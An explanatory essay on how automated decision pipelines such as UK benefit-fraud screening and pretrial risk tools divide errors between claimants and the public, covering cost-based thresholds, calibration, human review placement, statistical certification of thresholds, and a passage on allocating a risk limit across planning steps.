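# Human discretion over how automated decision pipelines allocate risk

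## How a pipeline distributes risk and where a person can act

An automated decision pipeline is a sequence of steps in which software scores a case, applies a rule to the score, and acts or recommends an action. Welfare agencies use such pipelines to check claims, banks to approve credit, and employers to screen applicants. Some pipelines use machine learning to derive their scoring method from past cases, while others apply fixed rules that an official wrote. All of them make mistakes, and each mistake harms someone. A pipeline's risk allocation is how the expected errors and the resulting harms are divided among the people, groups or stages it affects.

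People shape how a pipeline allocates risk through discretion, the range of choices a person may make without another's approval. An official who picks the cut-off for an investigation has discretion over thousands of cases at once, while a caseworker who approves a doubtful claim has it over one. Adding a person doesn't by itself make a pipeline safer or fairer. A lot depends on where in the pipeline the person acts and what they can find out there.

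### Who pays at each step

In Britain, people waiting for their first payment of Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, can ask for an advance. *Universal Credit Advances Model*, a public record from the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), describes how the department screens these requests for fraud. A machine-learning model uses data from the claim to estimate the probability of fraud. If that probability is high, an employee reviews the available information and approves or declines the request. Other requests can be approved automatically. A claimant can appeal against a refusal or apply again. The steps in this pipeline are therefore data, score, rule, action and appeal.

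DWP estimates that the model is about three times as effective as random selection at identifying fraud risk. The National Audit Office's *DWP begins to make headway tackling benefit fraud and error* puts the savings since May 2022 at £4.4 million and records a parliamentary committee's concern about how machine learning might affect vulnerable claimants. Such savings and harms affect different people, so a single accuracy figure can't show whether a pipeline works well.

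The steps of a second British pipeline are easier to tell apart because it went wrong in public. HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the tax authority, pays Child Benefit to UK residents with children. In 2024 it piloted the use of airline data to find claimants who had moved abroad, and in 2025 it began a wider rollout. The National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) reconstructs what happened after the fairly successful pilot.

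The trouble started with the airline records, which register an intention to travel, so a cancelled trip can look like a departure. Someone who flew out of Northern Ireland and came home through Ireland, over the land border, appeared never to have returned. This gap in the records harmed residents of Northern Ireland.

In the pilot, experienced staff checked payroll tax records for signs of continuing UK employment before HMRC contacted anyone, which removed 12% of the matches. For the wider rollout, HMRC had to use temporary staff, judged the check too complicated for them, and moved it to the end of the process. This saved HMRC some work at the start, but meant that more eligible families had to prove where they lived.

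HMRC made each error more harmful by suspending payments before asking for evidence. People who had travelled to countries in the European Economic Area got a 14-page letter with over 70 standard questions. In the second rollout, from March 2026, HMRC gave claimants a month to respond before it suspended payments. Even if every match stays the same, this change moves risk from eligible families to the public. An eligible family now has time to respond before it loses money, but the public pays an ineligible family for another month.

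Correction was the last stage, and claimants did much of the work. HMRC handled over 22,500 calls about the first rollout. By April 2026, it had confirmed that 59% of the 23,794 suspended claims (about 14,000) were eligible, according to the National Audit Office's *HMRC must apply lessons from innovative attempts to reduce child benefit fraud*. That figure depends partly on how thoroughly HMRC checked, since it had begun to accept confirmation by telephone without documents. HMRC estimated gross savings of £60 million from the same rollout and had paid a total of £3,200 in compensation to 51 people.

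A risk score can do harm before anybody acts on it. SyRI, a Dutch government system, produced risk reports on possible welfare fraud. In 2020, the District Court of The Hague held that submitting a risk report already had a significant effect on the person concerned (*Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment*, 2025).

### Two kinds of error in 10,000 claims

A hypothetical agency receives 10,000 benefit claims a month. Its software gives each one a risk score, the estimated probability that the claim is invalid. The scores fall into four bands.

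| Risk score | Claims | Expected invalid | Expected valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 7,000 | 140 | 6,860 |
| 0.10 | 1,500 | 150 | 1,350 |
| 0.30 | 1,000 | 300 | 700 |
| 0.70 | 500 | 350 | 150 |
| All | 10,000 | 940 | 9,060 |

The invented figure of 9.4% for the share of claims that are invalid is not outlandish. Civil Service World's *Digital and data challenges could hamper DWP's fraud strategy, NAO warns* gives the overpayment rate for Universal Credit as 9.7% in 2024-25, although that is a share of money rather than of claims.

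If the agency pays an invalid claim, the public bears the loss. This error is called a false negative because the system was checking for invalidity and failed to detect it. If the agency refuses a valid claim, which is a false positive, the claimant bears the loss.

Suppose the agency refuses only the claims that score 0.70. It stops 350 invalid claims, refuses 150 valid ones and pays 590 invalid ones. If it lowers its threshold, the score at which the action changes, so that it also refuses the 0.30 band, it stops 650 invalid claims, refuses 850 valid ones and pays 290 invalid ones. Without making the software any better or worse, the lower threshold prevents 300 wrong payments and denies money to 700 more people who were entitled to it.

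A formula can turn the relative seriousness of the two errors into a threshold, but someone has to decide how serious each error is. *How to account for automated decision systems in the public domain?* likewise argues that, in government systems generally, a decision about acceptable error rates reflects a value judgement, and that the public should be able to see and understand the error analysis behind it.

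### What calibration does and doesn't settle

The table works only because the scores are calibrated, meaning that, for example, about 30% of claims scored 0.30 are invalid. Calibration lets the agency calculate how many errors to expect from a rule before committing to it, though it is a weaker property than it sounds.

If the software gave all 10,000 claims a score of 0.094, the scores would be calibrated but useless for telling valid claims from invalid ones. If the agency instead merged its two upper bands, the 1,500 claims in them would all score about 0.43, and the scores would still be calibrated. The agency would then pay all 1,500 at a threshold of 0.50 and refuse all of them, including 850 valid ones, at a threshold of 0.40.

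*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) explains how such merging can work against a particular group. Take a lender that scores applicants only by postal district. If black and white applicants within each district default at similar rates, the scores are calibrated, meaning that a given score indicates about the same risk for both groups. But if black applicants tend to live in districts with higher default rates, the lender will still turn away creditworthy black applicants whom it would have approved using a fuller score.

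A further difficulty arises when groups differ in how often their claims are invalid. Let *p* be the invalid share in a group, *x* the average score of its valid claims and *y* the average score of its invalid ones. Calibration forces the overall average score to equal *p*, so

(1 − *p*)*x* + *py* = *p*.

In the invented example, *p* is 0.094, *x* is about 0.065 and *y* is about 0.375. If another group has twice the invalid share, 0.188, and its invalid claims also score 0.375 on average, the equation gives *x* ≈ 0.145. Valid claimants in that group score, on average, more than twice as high as those in the original group, though they are just as entitled to the money.

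*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016) proves that this is unavoidable. When two groups have different values of *p*, their equations share only one solution, *x* = 0 and *y* = 1, which is perfect prediction. Better information narrows the gap, but unless prediction is perfect, someone must decide whether to give up calibration or equal average scores. That decision determines which claimants bear the remaining disparity.

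### Uncertainty about the case and about the model

Two claims can both score 0.30 for different reasons. For one, the agency may have thousands of past claims just like it, 30% of which proved invalid. For the other, the agency may have hardly any, so the true rate among such claims could just as easily be 5% or 60%.

Researchers call the uncertainty in the familiar kind of claim aleatoric and the uncertainty in the unfamiliar kind epistemic. This section calls them "uncertainty about the case" and "uncertainty about the model". *JUCAL* (2026) distinguishes them by what reduces them. More training data of the same sort should shrink uncertainty about the model but won't shrink uncertainty about the case, though new information about each case can.

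In Northern Ireland, HMRC could have used payroll records to identify claimants who had come home by road, because these records added a different fact about the same person. More airline records would never have identified them. HMRC later restored a payroll check at the start, added sea and rail crossings to the data, and removed from the exercise Northern Ireland claimants who had travelled to Ireland.

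The boundary between chance and missing knowledge can shift. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) gives the example of a coin toss, which counts as chance until somebody measures the coin's physical state and then looks like a gap in knowledge. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) proposes starting from the decision and asking how much the uncertainty that matters to it would shrink with more data. A benefits agency would then ask what anyone could still find out about a claim before the agency has to act, and whether that would change the action.

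### Five places for a person

A person can enter the pipeline at five points. Their reach in the invented example differs enormously.

| Place | What a person can change | Claims it touches | How late it sees harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting the rule | Data, checks, threshold, default action | All 10,000 a month | Beforehand as a forecast; afterwards in the totals |
| Deciding referred cases | Whether to pay or refuse a claim that the rule sends to a person | 1,000 a month if the agency refers the 0.30 band | Before the action, while the claimant waits |
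| Overriding single decisions | One recommendation at a time | Only claims that a reviewer opens and disagrees with | Just before the action, or soon after if the software acts first |
| Hearing appeals | One refusal and its consequences | At most 500 a month if the agency refuses the 0.70 band | After the claimant has gone without money |
| Stopping the system | Whether the pipeline keeps acting | Every claim from then on | Once harm has grown into a visible pattern |

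Setting the rule affects by far the most people and can attract the least attention. The National Audit Office found that HMRC made its key changes at an operational level, with no formal risk assessment and no single senior person accountable for the whole exercise. Moving the payroll check changed the risk for everyone in the rollout, though whoever moved it probably thought of it as a staffing matter.

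An agency that learns of its errors only through appeals will miss the invalid claims it paid. If the agency refuses the 0.70 band, the 150 valid claimants in it have a reason to appeal, but nobody will appeal against the 590 invalid claims that the agency paid. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, recommends auditing a sample of decision logs that includes both positive and negative outcomes in its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026). The checklist mentions 10% as a possible rate, which here would mean 1,000 claims a month.

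Stopping the system affects every case the rule covers, but someone has to notice the pattern first. HMRC started its rollout in August 2025 and scaled it up in September. Calls from claimants rose during October, and HMRC stopped opening new enquiries at the end of that month. By then it had suspended nearly 24,000 claims. The EDPS checklist includes giving operators "stop-the-line" authority, so that they can halt the whole system if they suspect a systemic fault, without fear of reprisal. Restarting slowly can also limit the damage from the next mistake. When HMRC resumed in March 2026, it capped new cases at 50 a week, then raised the cap to 100 in the second half of April.

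### In, on and over the loop

Much writing on human oversight uses a different vocabulary, in which the "loop" is the cycle of scoring and acting. The *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework*, from Singapore's Personal Data Protection Commission (PDPC), gives official definitions. A human is *in the loop* if no decision takes effect unless a person acts, and *out of the loop* if software has full control and no one can override it. A human *over the loop*, or *on the loop*, monitors the system, can take control when something goes wrong, and can adjust its parameters while it runs.

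*Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) draws finer distinctions, using *on the loop* for a supervisor who intervenes only when necessary and *in command* for someone who determines how the system works at a high level.

A person who decides referred cases is "in the loop". So is a person who can override a decision, if the software waits for their approval. If the software acts unless someone objects, the person is "on the loop", as is someone who can only stop the system. Setting the rule counts as "over the loop" in the PDPC's terms and "in command" in those of Chiodo and colleagues. Appeals fit none of these terms well, because the pipeline has already acted by the time someone appeals.

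The labels describe a person's place in the process, and a single product can need several. One of the PDPC's examples is Suade Labs, whose software helps financial institutions with regulatory reporting. Suade keeps experts in the loop to interpret results, because a wrong recommendation could be costly. It puts people over the loop for tuning, because customers differ on whether they prefer false positives or false negatives.

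A label also doesn't establish that the person can change anything. Chiodo and colleagues offer a sharper test, borrowed from the theory of computation. They ask whether the process ever puts a *real query* to the person, meaning one where different answers allow different possible outcomes. In trivial monitoring, there are no real queries and the person can at most halt the machine, as when a caseworker can only freeze a batch of payments. In endpoint action, there is one real query at the end and the person makes the final choice, as when a caseworker decides a referred claim. In involved interaction, there are many real queries and the person and software pass the work back and forth, as when a caseworker adds a new payslip, has the software score the claim again and then asks for another document. Chiodo and colleagues think involved interaction has the greatest potential for safety,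 but warn that it also makes it harder to say who was responsible for the result.

Singapore's newer framework for AI agents comes closer to specifying where a person should act. Under it, organisations should define significant checkpoints that require a person's approval and limit in advance what an agent can do and access, according to FutureCIO's *Singapore unveils new Model AI Governance Framework for agentic AI*.

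*Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (EDPS, 2025) describes real-time oversight as potentially the most consequential kind, because a person can still intervene before the output takes effect. That seems right for a single claimant but doubtful for the total number of errors. A reviewer who saves one family from a wrongful suspension does not help the thousands of others affected by the same bad rule.

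### What discretion adds and what it costs

The best argument for discretion is private information, meaning what the person knows about a case and the system does not. A caseworker who phones a claimant and learns that she flew home from Dublin has reduced the uncertainty about her case. A reviewer who decided every case in the 0.30 band correctly could prevent at most 300 wrong payments a month if the agency would otherwise pay the whole band, or 700 wrong refusals if it would otherwise refuse the whole band.

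This argument is stronger for some decisions than for others. Somebody can check whether a family lives in Britain, but nobody can yet check whether a borrower will default or a prisoner will reoffend. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) examines consumer credit and reoffending, and points out that when a system abstains and leaves such a forecast to a person, that person cannot observe the outcome in advance either.

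Discretion can also bring in values that the rule omits. Mitrou, Janssen and Loukis (2021) observe in *Human Control and Discretion in AI-driven Decision-making in Government* that discretion lets officials take specific circumstances into account. They want more human control where the relevant facts are unstructured or missing from past data, where it isn't clear which law applies, or where officials must balance competing rights. They also note that, with discretion, two people in the same position may get different treatment.

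Taking discretion away from caseworkers doesn't eliminate it. In *Bureaucracy as a Lens for Analyzing and Designing Algorithmic Systems*, Pääkkönen, Nelimarkka and colleagues (2020) draw on the sociologist Michel Crozier's study of a French industrial monopoly, which had rigid rules for nearly everything except machine breakdowns. Only the maintenance workers could repair the machines, so they gained power. Pääkkönen and colleagues argue that human judgement is likewise concentrated wherever an algorithm leaves uncertainty, because software can't reconsider its criteria when a new kind of case turns up. If an agency forbids overrides, its staff may exercise judgement in how they enter the data.

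Human review also brings delay, cost, noise and bias. The delay can be small. DWP reports that high-risk advances approved by an employee reach claimants a median of one day later than those approved automatically. Noise, the scatter in human judgement, can do more damage than that. A reviewer who is wrong about one claim in ten, valid or invalid, would make 100 errors in the 0.30 band, compared with 300 if the agency paid everyone. In the 0.02 band, the same reviewer would make 700 errors, refusing 686 valid claims and paying 14 invalid ones, compared with 140 errors under automatic payment. Bias does not average out as noise may. If reviewers doubt one group more than another, extra reviews mean extra wrongful refusals for that group.

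Combining a person with software can also produce what legal scholars quoted by the EDPS call "the worst of both worlds", in which people slow the software down and their biases make its decisions less consistent, while its speed and rigidity leave them little room for judgement. Whether overrides improve decisions in practice has to be measured. But according to the EDPS checklist, a system that requires frequent human intervention to avoid harm should stay out of production until someone has fixed it.

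## Setting the threshold that divides the errors

An agency can easily end up with a threshold without ever weighing the harm from each of the two errors, even though the formula that converts those harms into a threshold takes only a few lines to derive.

### From two costs to a threshold

Suppose a claim has probability *p* of being invalid. Let C_R be the cost of refusing a valid claim and C_P the cost of paying an invalid one. An agency that refuses the claim is wrong with probability 1 − *p*, so refusing has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × C_R. Paying has an expected cost of *p* × C_P. Refusing is the cheaper option when

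*p* × C_P > (1 − *p*) × C_R, which rearranges to *p* > C_R/(C_R + C_P).

In *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, Elkan (2001) derived this rule for any decision between two actions. The threshold depends only on how bad one error is relative to the other. If refusing a valid claim is four times as bad as paying an invalid one, the threshold is 4/(4 + 1), or 0.8, whether the agency measures the harm in pounds or in days of hardship.

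The rule can recommend refusing something that is probably fine. Elkan's example is a bank deciding whether to approve a card purchase. Refusing an honest customer costs the bank $20 because it annoys the customer, and refusing a fraudster gains it $20. Approving a fraudulent purchase loses the whole amount, while approving an honest one earns 2% of it. With these figures, the bank should refuse a $100 purchase if the probability of fraud is above about 15%, and a $1,000 purchase if it is above about 4%. *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) notes that each case can have its own threshold when costs vary this much between cases. A benefits agency might want stronger evidence before refusing someone with no savings.

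The cost of each error should be the difference between the costs of the wrong decision and the right one for the same claim, counting everyone the decision affects. If an agency counts only its own money, refusing a valid claim saves money, so C_R is negative. Elkan shows that when an error costs less than the correct decision, the policy that minimizes total cost is to treat every case alike, which here means refusing every claim. C_R therefore has to include the claimant's missed rent, debts and months of appealing.

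The formula also needs calibrated probabilities. *To do or not to do* (2021) points out that scores that only rank cases are not enough. An agency with uncalibrated scores can instead try many thresholds on past cases with known outcomes and keep the one with the lowest total loss from errors. The widely used software library scikit-learn has a tool for this.

If a prediction model has the wrong basic form, the threshold that would be best for true probabilities may not be best for the model's estimates (Dominitz and Manski 2025, *Regret in Treatment Choice when Welfare Varies with an Uncertain Event*). In the paper's calculations, some badly specified models still led to decisions close to the best achievable, but only when the threshold was suitably chosen and risk was known never to fall as the predictor rose.

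### Three thresholds, one model

In the example of 10,000 claims, three different judgements about the costs lead to three very different months.

| Threshold | A wrongful refusal is... | Claims refused | Wrongful refusals | Wrongful payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | four times as bad as a wrongful payment | 0 | 0 | 940 |
| 0.5 | as bad as a wrongful payment | 500 | 150 | 590 |
| 0.2 | a quarter as bad as a wrongful payment | 1,500 | 850 | 290 |

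All three rows use the same model. A threshold of 0.5 produces the fewest errors, 740 against 940 and 1,140, so it is the best choice if accuracy is the only measure. But if a wrongful refusal counts four times as much as a wrongful payment, the agency would do best to refuse nobody on the score alone. That gives a weighted total of 940, against 1,190 for the 0.5 threshold and 3,690 for the remaining row.

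More data about claims can make the probabilities more accurate, and research on what happens to refused claimants can improve estimates of the harm a wrong refusal does. But how much public money the agency should risk to spare one family a month without income is a choice of values that neither can settle.

The agency may not need an exact ratio. Since no claim in the example scores between 0.30 and 0.70, every threshold in that gap produces the same decisions. Someone who thinks a wrongful refusal is half as bad as a wrongful payment and someone who thinks it is twice as bad can agree on the rule. Real scores are more finely spread, but finding out which disagreements would change a decision is still useful. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026), a study of whether to route donated kidneys outside the normal allocation sequence, reports results for seven cost ratios fixed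 in advance, from 0.1 to 9.

### Thresholds that nobody chose

Elkan observes that standard learning methods aim for accuracy and so implicitly use a threshold of 0.5. An agency that installs such a system and accepts its yes-or-no output treats the two errors as equally bad, probably without noticing.

Any threshold can be turned back into a ratio of how bad the two errors are. Dominitz and Manski cite an American guideline that recommends considering preventive medication when a person's predicted five-year risk of invasive breast cancer exceeds 0.0166. Under the cost formula, this threshold implies that failing to medicate someone who would develop cancer is about 59 times as bad as medicating someone who wouldn't. That may well be reasonable, but doctors and patients can argue about it only when it is stated as a ratio.

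Performance targets can also hide the choice. *Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions* (2026) describes the common practice of setting a threshold to reach a minimum sensitivity, the share of true cases that the system catches. Suppose a minister tells the agency to catch 60% of invalid claims. A threshold of 0.5 catches only 37%, so the agency has to move to 0.2, which catches 69% and wrongly refuses 850 people, a number the minister may never have heard.

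Language models come with their own default thresholds. Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, studied medical triage, where the errors are missing an emergency and sending someone to hospital unnecessarily. They gave models written patient cases and asked, in separate queries, for the probability of an emergency and for a recommendation. A model that recommends hospital at a low stated probability is acting as if a missed emergency were much worse than an unnecessary visit. The researchers estimated how many times worse it would have to be to best fit each model's decisions. This ratio varied widely between models, and with how much reasoning the same model did. An organisation that swaps one model for another may therefore change its threshold by accident.

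Yamin and colleagues also re-examined an earlier test of ChatGPT Health, a consumer service that had caught only 48% of emergencies while wrongly referring about 10% of other cases. GPT-5-mini, the model reportedly behind the service, was good at ranking cases by urgency, so they didn't think poor diagnosis was the main problem. When they told GPT-5-mini that a missed emergency was five or ten times as bad as an unnecessary referral, the share of emergencies caught rose by roughly 50%, with no increase in unnecessary referrals. A badly placed threshold can't be the whole explanation, though, because the service caught fewer emergencies than the model's own probabilities should have allowed at the same rate of unnecessary referrals. The researchers also could not reproduce the service's exact configuration.

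A model may not apply the ratio it is given, so whoever sets the ratio needs to check the resulting decisions. Some models barely changed their decisions in response to the ratio when run without reasoning, and the Claude models changed theirs in the right direction but by less than the instructions asked.

### Who should choose, and how to ask them

A vendor is poorly placed to set the threshold because it doesn't know the local consequences and seldom bears them. Yamin and colleagues note that a crowded city hospital and a remote clinic may reasonably want different trade-offs from the same model. A manager knows the consequences better but is responsible for a budget that includes wrongful payments but mostly leaves out the hardship caused by wrongful refusals.

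For a public benefit, then, the legislature or a senior official who answers to it should set the cost ratio, or at least a permitted range, after asking the people affected. The manager can turn the ratio into a threshold, and the vendor can supply calibrated scores and the expected errors at several settings. If publishing the threshold would help people cheat, the agency could keep it private and publish the expected number of errors of each type.

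One can ask people how many wrongful payments they would accept to prevent one wrongful refusal. An answer of *k* gives a threshold of *k*/(*k* + 1). Few people have a ready answer to such an abstract question, so it helps to show them the consequences too. In the example, moving the threshold from 0.5 to 0.2 adds 700 wrongful refusals and prevents 300 wrongful payments. Anyone who favours that change must think a wrongful payment at least 2.3 times as bad as a wrongful refusal, and may change their mind on hearing this. One can also infer a ratio from past decisions, using the method that Yamin and colleagues used on models, but that ratio will reproduce whatever was wrong with the old practice.

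Surveys can compare harms that have no common price. Stevenson and Mayson (2022), in *Pretrial Detention and the Value of Liberty*, asked people to imagine being a crime victim and being a jail detainee. The Appeal's *Virtually no one is dangerous enough to justify jail* gives a sample question, in which respondents choose between a month in jail and being robbed. The answers implied that even short detention does grave harm, and that only an extremely high risk of serious crime would justify detaining someone. Stevenson and Mayson concluded that no existing risk assessment tool could identify people who pose such a risk. On their valuation, no threshold on these tools' scores would justify detention.

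Inquest, a publication on criminal justice, points out that the method measures harm only to the person directly affected, so it doesn't count harm to a detainee's children. Inquest also reports that a related study by Bambauer and Roth found women more willing than men to suffer a physical attack to avoid prison, whereas Stevenson and Mayson had found no such difference. If groups value the harms differently, an average ratio will suit some of them badly.

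### A policy table between score and action

Pretrial release in American courts is a real case in which the choice of values is in a separate document. After an arrest, a judge decides whether to release the person before trial and on what conditions. Many places use the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which scores a defendant from 1 to 6 on the risk of missing court and, separately, on the risk of a new arrest. A local table called a release conditions matrix then assigns a level of supervision to each pair of scores, since the PSA itself contains no recommendations.

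Two such tables assign different levels of supervision to a defendant who scores 4 on both scales. The City of New Orleans' *New Orleans Public Safety Assessment Model* places that person in the fourth of five levels, intensive supervision, with two meetings and two phone calls a month. The Calaveras County Superior Court and Probation Department's *Sample Release Matrix, using the Public Safety Assessment (PSA)* places the same person in the lowest level, with court reminders and the conditions the law requires of everyone. The Calaveras table also lists the probabilities for these scores, a 73% chance of appearing in court and a 68% chance of avoiding arrest. Both places can accept those estimates and still disagree about how much supervision a 32% risk of arrest justifies.

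Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research (APPR), an initiative that supports users of the PSA, calls for a local team to fill in the boxes. Its *Guide to the Release Conditions Matrix* says the team usually includes judges, prosecutors, defence lawyers, police, jail and court staff, and victim services. Its *Promoting Success* adds community members. The team decides what should typically happen to a person with each pair of scores, but the judge may depart from that decision.

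The team doesn't yet know how well the scores predict local behaviour, so it has to start with success rates from the places where researchers developed the tool, then revise the table as its own results come in. It also can't assume that extra supervision is harmless. APPR cites two studies in which low-risk people did no better, or did worse, under monitoring. APPR also says the table should never include detention, a decision it leaves to the law, but New Orleans attaches a detention hearing to its highest level.

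Kentucky's legislature tied a bail recommendation to the state's existing risk scores. The state scored defendants from 0 to 24 with its own tool and told judges whether each was low, moderate or high risk. In June 2011, a new law recommended that judges set no money bail for anyone scoring 13 or less, which covered the low and moderate groups. According to McKay's *Who decides?* (2025), these groups made up 90% of cases just before the law passed, but judges released only 32% of them without money bail.

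Because the scoring stayed the same, the law makes it unusually easy to isolate the effect of a recommendation. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright (2025) compared cases on either side of the cut-off before and after the change. Allowing for the possibility that some judges had previously ignored the risk levels, Albright estimates that the recommendation increased lenient bail decisions by 30–40% in cases near the cut-off. One likely reason is that a judge who follows a recommendation can share the blame if the defendant reoffends.

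A brief from the American Constitution Society (2018) found that reforms of this kind in Kentucky and Virginia had little or no effect on incarceration rates, and that judges varied widely in how closely they followed the recommendations. This is compatible with Albright's finding, because Albright measured bail decisions near a cut-off, while the brief measured how many people were incarcerated. A legislature that sets an advisory threshold can change decisions without getting the overall result it wanted.

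### Certifying a threshold with expert labels

The error counts so far have been forecasts. Before relying on a threshold, an agency can have experienced staff check a random sample of the decisions the threshold would produce. It can then use their verdicts, called labels, to test whether the error rate is below a stated limit.

Suppose an agency allows at most 5% of automatically paid claims to be invalid. If the true rate were exactly 5%, a random sample of 59 paid claims would contain no invalid ones with probability 0.95⁵⁹, or about 4.8%. So if staff check 59 claims and find no errors, the agency can state with 95% confidence that the rate is below 5%, and 59 is the smallest sample that allows this.

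That holds for one rule chosen in advance. An agency that tests 20 rules has 20 chances to approve a bad one by luck. The simplest correction splits the 5% risk of a false approval equally, leaving 0.25% for each rule. Each rule then needs 117 labels without an error, because 0.95¹¹⁷ is just under 0.0025. A label can count towards several rules if the labelled claim would have been paid under all of them.

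These label counts are minimums because they assume the sample contains no errors. A single error raises the requirement for one rule from 59 labels to 93. In the claims example, 8,500 claims are paid at the 0.2 threshold, and 3.4% of them are invalid. That rate meets the limit, but a sample of 59 paid claims would contain no invalid ones only about one time in eight.

In this example, an agency that certified only its payments would end up with the rule that wrongly refuses 850 people, because the other two thresholds fail the test, with 6.2% and 9.4% of payments invalid. The agency needs either a second limit, on wrongful refusals, or a reviewer for the doubtful claims it would otherwise refuse.

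In the system Cho and Sun (2026) describe in *Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows*, one AI model answers a question and a second, the verifier, scores the answer between 0 and 1 and gives feedback. The first model can then try again. A rule sets the passing score and the maximum number of attempts. Answers that pass go out without human review, and a person handles the rest. Choosing a rule takes four steps.

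1. The organisation runs the system on pilot tasks, giving each task one of the candidate passing scores at random. An expert labels the first answer that passes as right or wrong.
2. For each rule, an exact binomial test calculates how likely it would be to see so few errors if the true error rate were at the limit. The 59-label calculation is the special case with no errors.
3. A correction called weighted Holm controls the risk of approving any bad rule. Every rule starts with a share of the permitted risk. The procedure tests the rule with the strongest evidence for its share first and, if that rule passes, divides its share among those left. It stops at the first failure.
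4. Among the approved rules, the organisation picks the one that automates most. If none passes, people handle everything.

Cho and Sun tried this on questions about company financial reports, with a 5% limit on errors and 90% confidence, a laxer standard than the 95% used above. They tested 30 rules, which combined three passing scores with up to ten attempts, and repeated the experiment 30 times for each number of labels. On average, the procedure automated 2.50% of new questions with 1,000 labels and 24.17% with 5,000. Errors among the released answers stayed near 1.2% throughout.

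The AI was the same in both cases, and the improvement came entirely from better evidence. One rule, which required a perfect verifier score within ten attempts, could automate 25% of the questions. With 1,000 labels, only 3 of the 30 runs approved it, and the other 27 automated nothing. With 5,000, 29 runs approved it. The averages therefore mostly reflect the chance that an organisation gets a quarter of its work automated rather than none.

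1,000 labels often failed, even though 59 can be enough, because the strict rule released far fewer answers than the looser ones. Only about an eighth of the labels applied to it, and one or two errors among those were enough to make it fail.

Simpler methods did worse. Releasing an answer after three or five high verifier scores in a row automated 77–87% of questions, but the error rates of 5.7–8.2% exceeded the 5% limit. Requiring every score to be perfect kept errors within the limit but automated at most 1.3% of questions.

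The number of labels needed for certification rises steeply as a system's error rate approaches the limit. In simulations by Cho and Sun, a system with an error rate five percentage points below the limit needed 600 labels to reach its automation target reliably, while one that was one point below needed 16,300. On a set of harder financial questions, 800 labels were never enough to approve any rule at the 5% limit. These results may also slightly overstate the method's performance, because the "expert" labels came from the benchmark's answers, regraded and corrected against the original reports. Working experts would make some mistakes and disagree with one another.

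### What breaks the guarantee

Certification applies to a particular system working on a particular stream of cases. Cho and Sun's proof assumes that both models stay fixed and that future tasks come from the same source as the pilot tasks. Updating either model, or changing the steps around the model, voids the certification. For example, HMRC's pilot with airline data did not test the wider rollout, because the rollout moved the payroll check.

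Drift, a gradual change in the cases themselves, is harder to spot. Elkan gives a formula for correcting probabilities when only the overall share of positive cases changes. If the share of invalid claims in the example halved to 4.7%, claims that the software scored at 0.30 would be invalid only about 17% of the time. At a threshold of 0.2, the agency should start paying them, but the uncorrected software would still recommend refusal. The agency can detect drift only by labelling fresh samples at intervals, including some of the claims it refuses.

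A low average error rate can also hide a high rate in one group. A system with an overall error rate of 1.2% can have a 20% error rate in a group that makes up a twentieth of the cases, if it makes almost no errors elsewhere. Such a disparity can arise even when the system has no data on group membership. *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms* estimates that an algorithm trained on New York City cases without information on race would recommend release for white defendants at a rate 8 percentage points higher than for Black defendants with the same potential for misconduct.

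The agency has to draw extra labels deliberately from a small group and test that group separately, applying the same correction for multiple tests if there are several groups. Enlarging the random sample instead is inefficient. If a group makes up a twentieth of the cases, a random sample of 1,000 labels would include about 50 from that group, too few to support a 5% limit for it even if all 50 decisions were correct.

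## Setting one risk limit for a chain of decisions

The threshold formula requires a number for how bad each error is, and sometimes nobody can give one. Scientists who send an unmanned submarine to map the seafloor may not know how many good measurements would make up for losing it, but they can still say that they would accept a 5% chance of losing it. That 5% is a risk limit, a cap that a person sets on the total probability of failure, or the total loss from it, across several decisions. Software then works out how much of the permitted risk to allocate to each step.

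Ono and Williams (2008), in *Efficient Motion Planning Algorithm for Stochastic Dynamic Systems*, gave this difficulty as a reason to limit the probability of failure rather than penalize it. Later simulations show how erratic the effects of penalties can be. Ono, Williams and Blackmore (2014), in *Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk*, had software plan routes past a randomly placed obstacle, with three sizes of penalty for a collision. Under the smallest penalty, every route went through the obstacle, because the benefit of a shorter path outweighed the penalty. Under a penalty ten times as large, the chance of a collision ranged from about 10% to 100%, depending on where the obstacle was.

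### Adding up the risks

A chance constraint is a requirement that a plan may break only with some small probability. A joint chance constraint covers the whole plan at once. For a mission with *T* steps and a limit of Δ, it is

Pr(no failure at any of the *T* steps) ≥ 1 − Δ.

This probability is hard to calculate, because the submarine's position at one step affects its position at the next. Planners get round the problem with Boole's inequality: the probability that at least one of several events happens is never greater than the sum of their separate probabilities. Suppose the software allots a risk of d₁ to the first step, d₂ to the second, and so on. If every step keeps to its allotment and

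d₁ + d₂ + … + d_T ≤ Δ,

the whole mission keeps to the limit. Each allotment becomes a safety margin. The smaller the allotment, the further the submarine has to stay from the seafloor at that step.

Dividing the limit equally, for example by allowing each of 20 steps 0.25% out of a total of 5%, is obvious but wasteful. Ono and Williams explain why using a racing car. A driver saves time by cutting a corner but not by driving close to the wall on a straight, so a good driver takes the risk at the corner and keeps well away from the wall on the straight.

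Their algorithm, iterative risk allocation, finds the "corners" by repeated planning.

1. Give every step an equal share of the limit.
2. Plan the best route that respects the resulting margins.
3. Find the steps where the route stays clear of its margin. They use less risk than they have, so cut their allotments part of the way towards what they use.
4. Share the freed risk equally among the steps where the route runs right along its margin.
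5. Plan again, and stop when the route barely improves.

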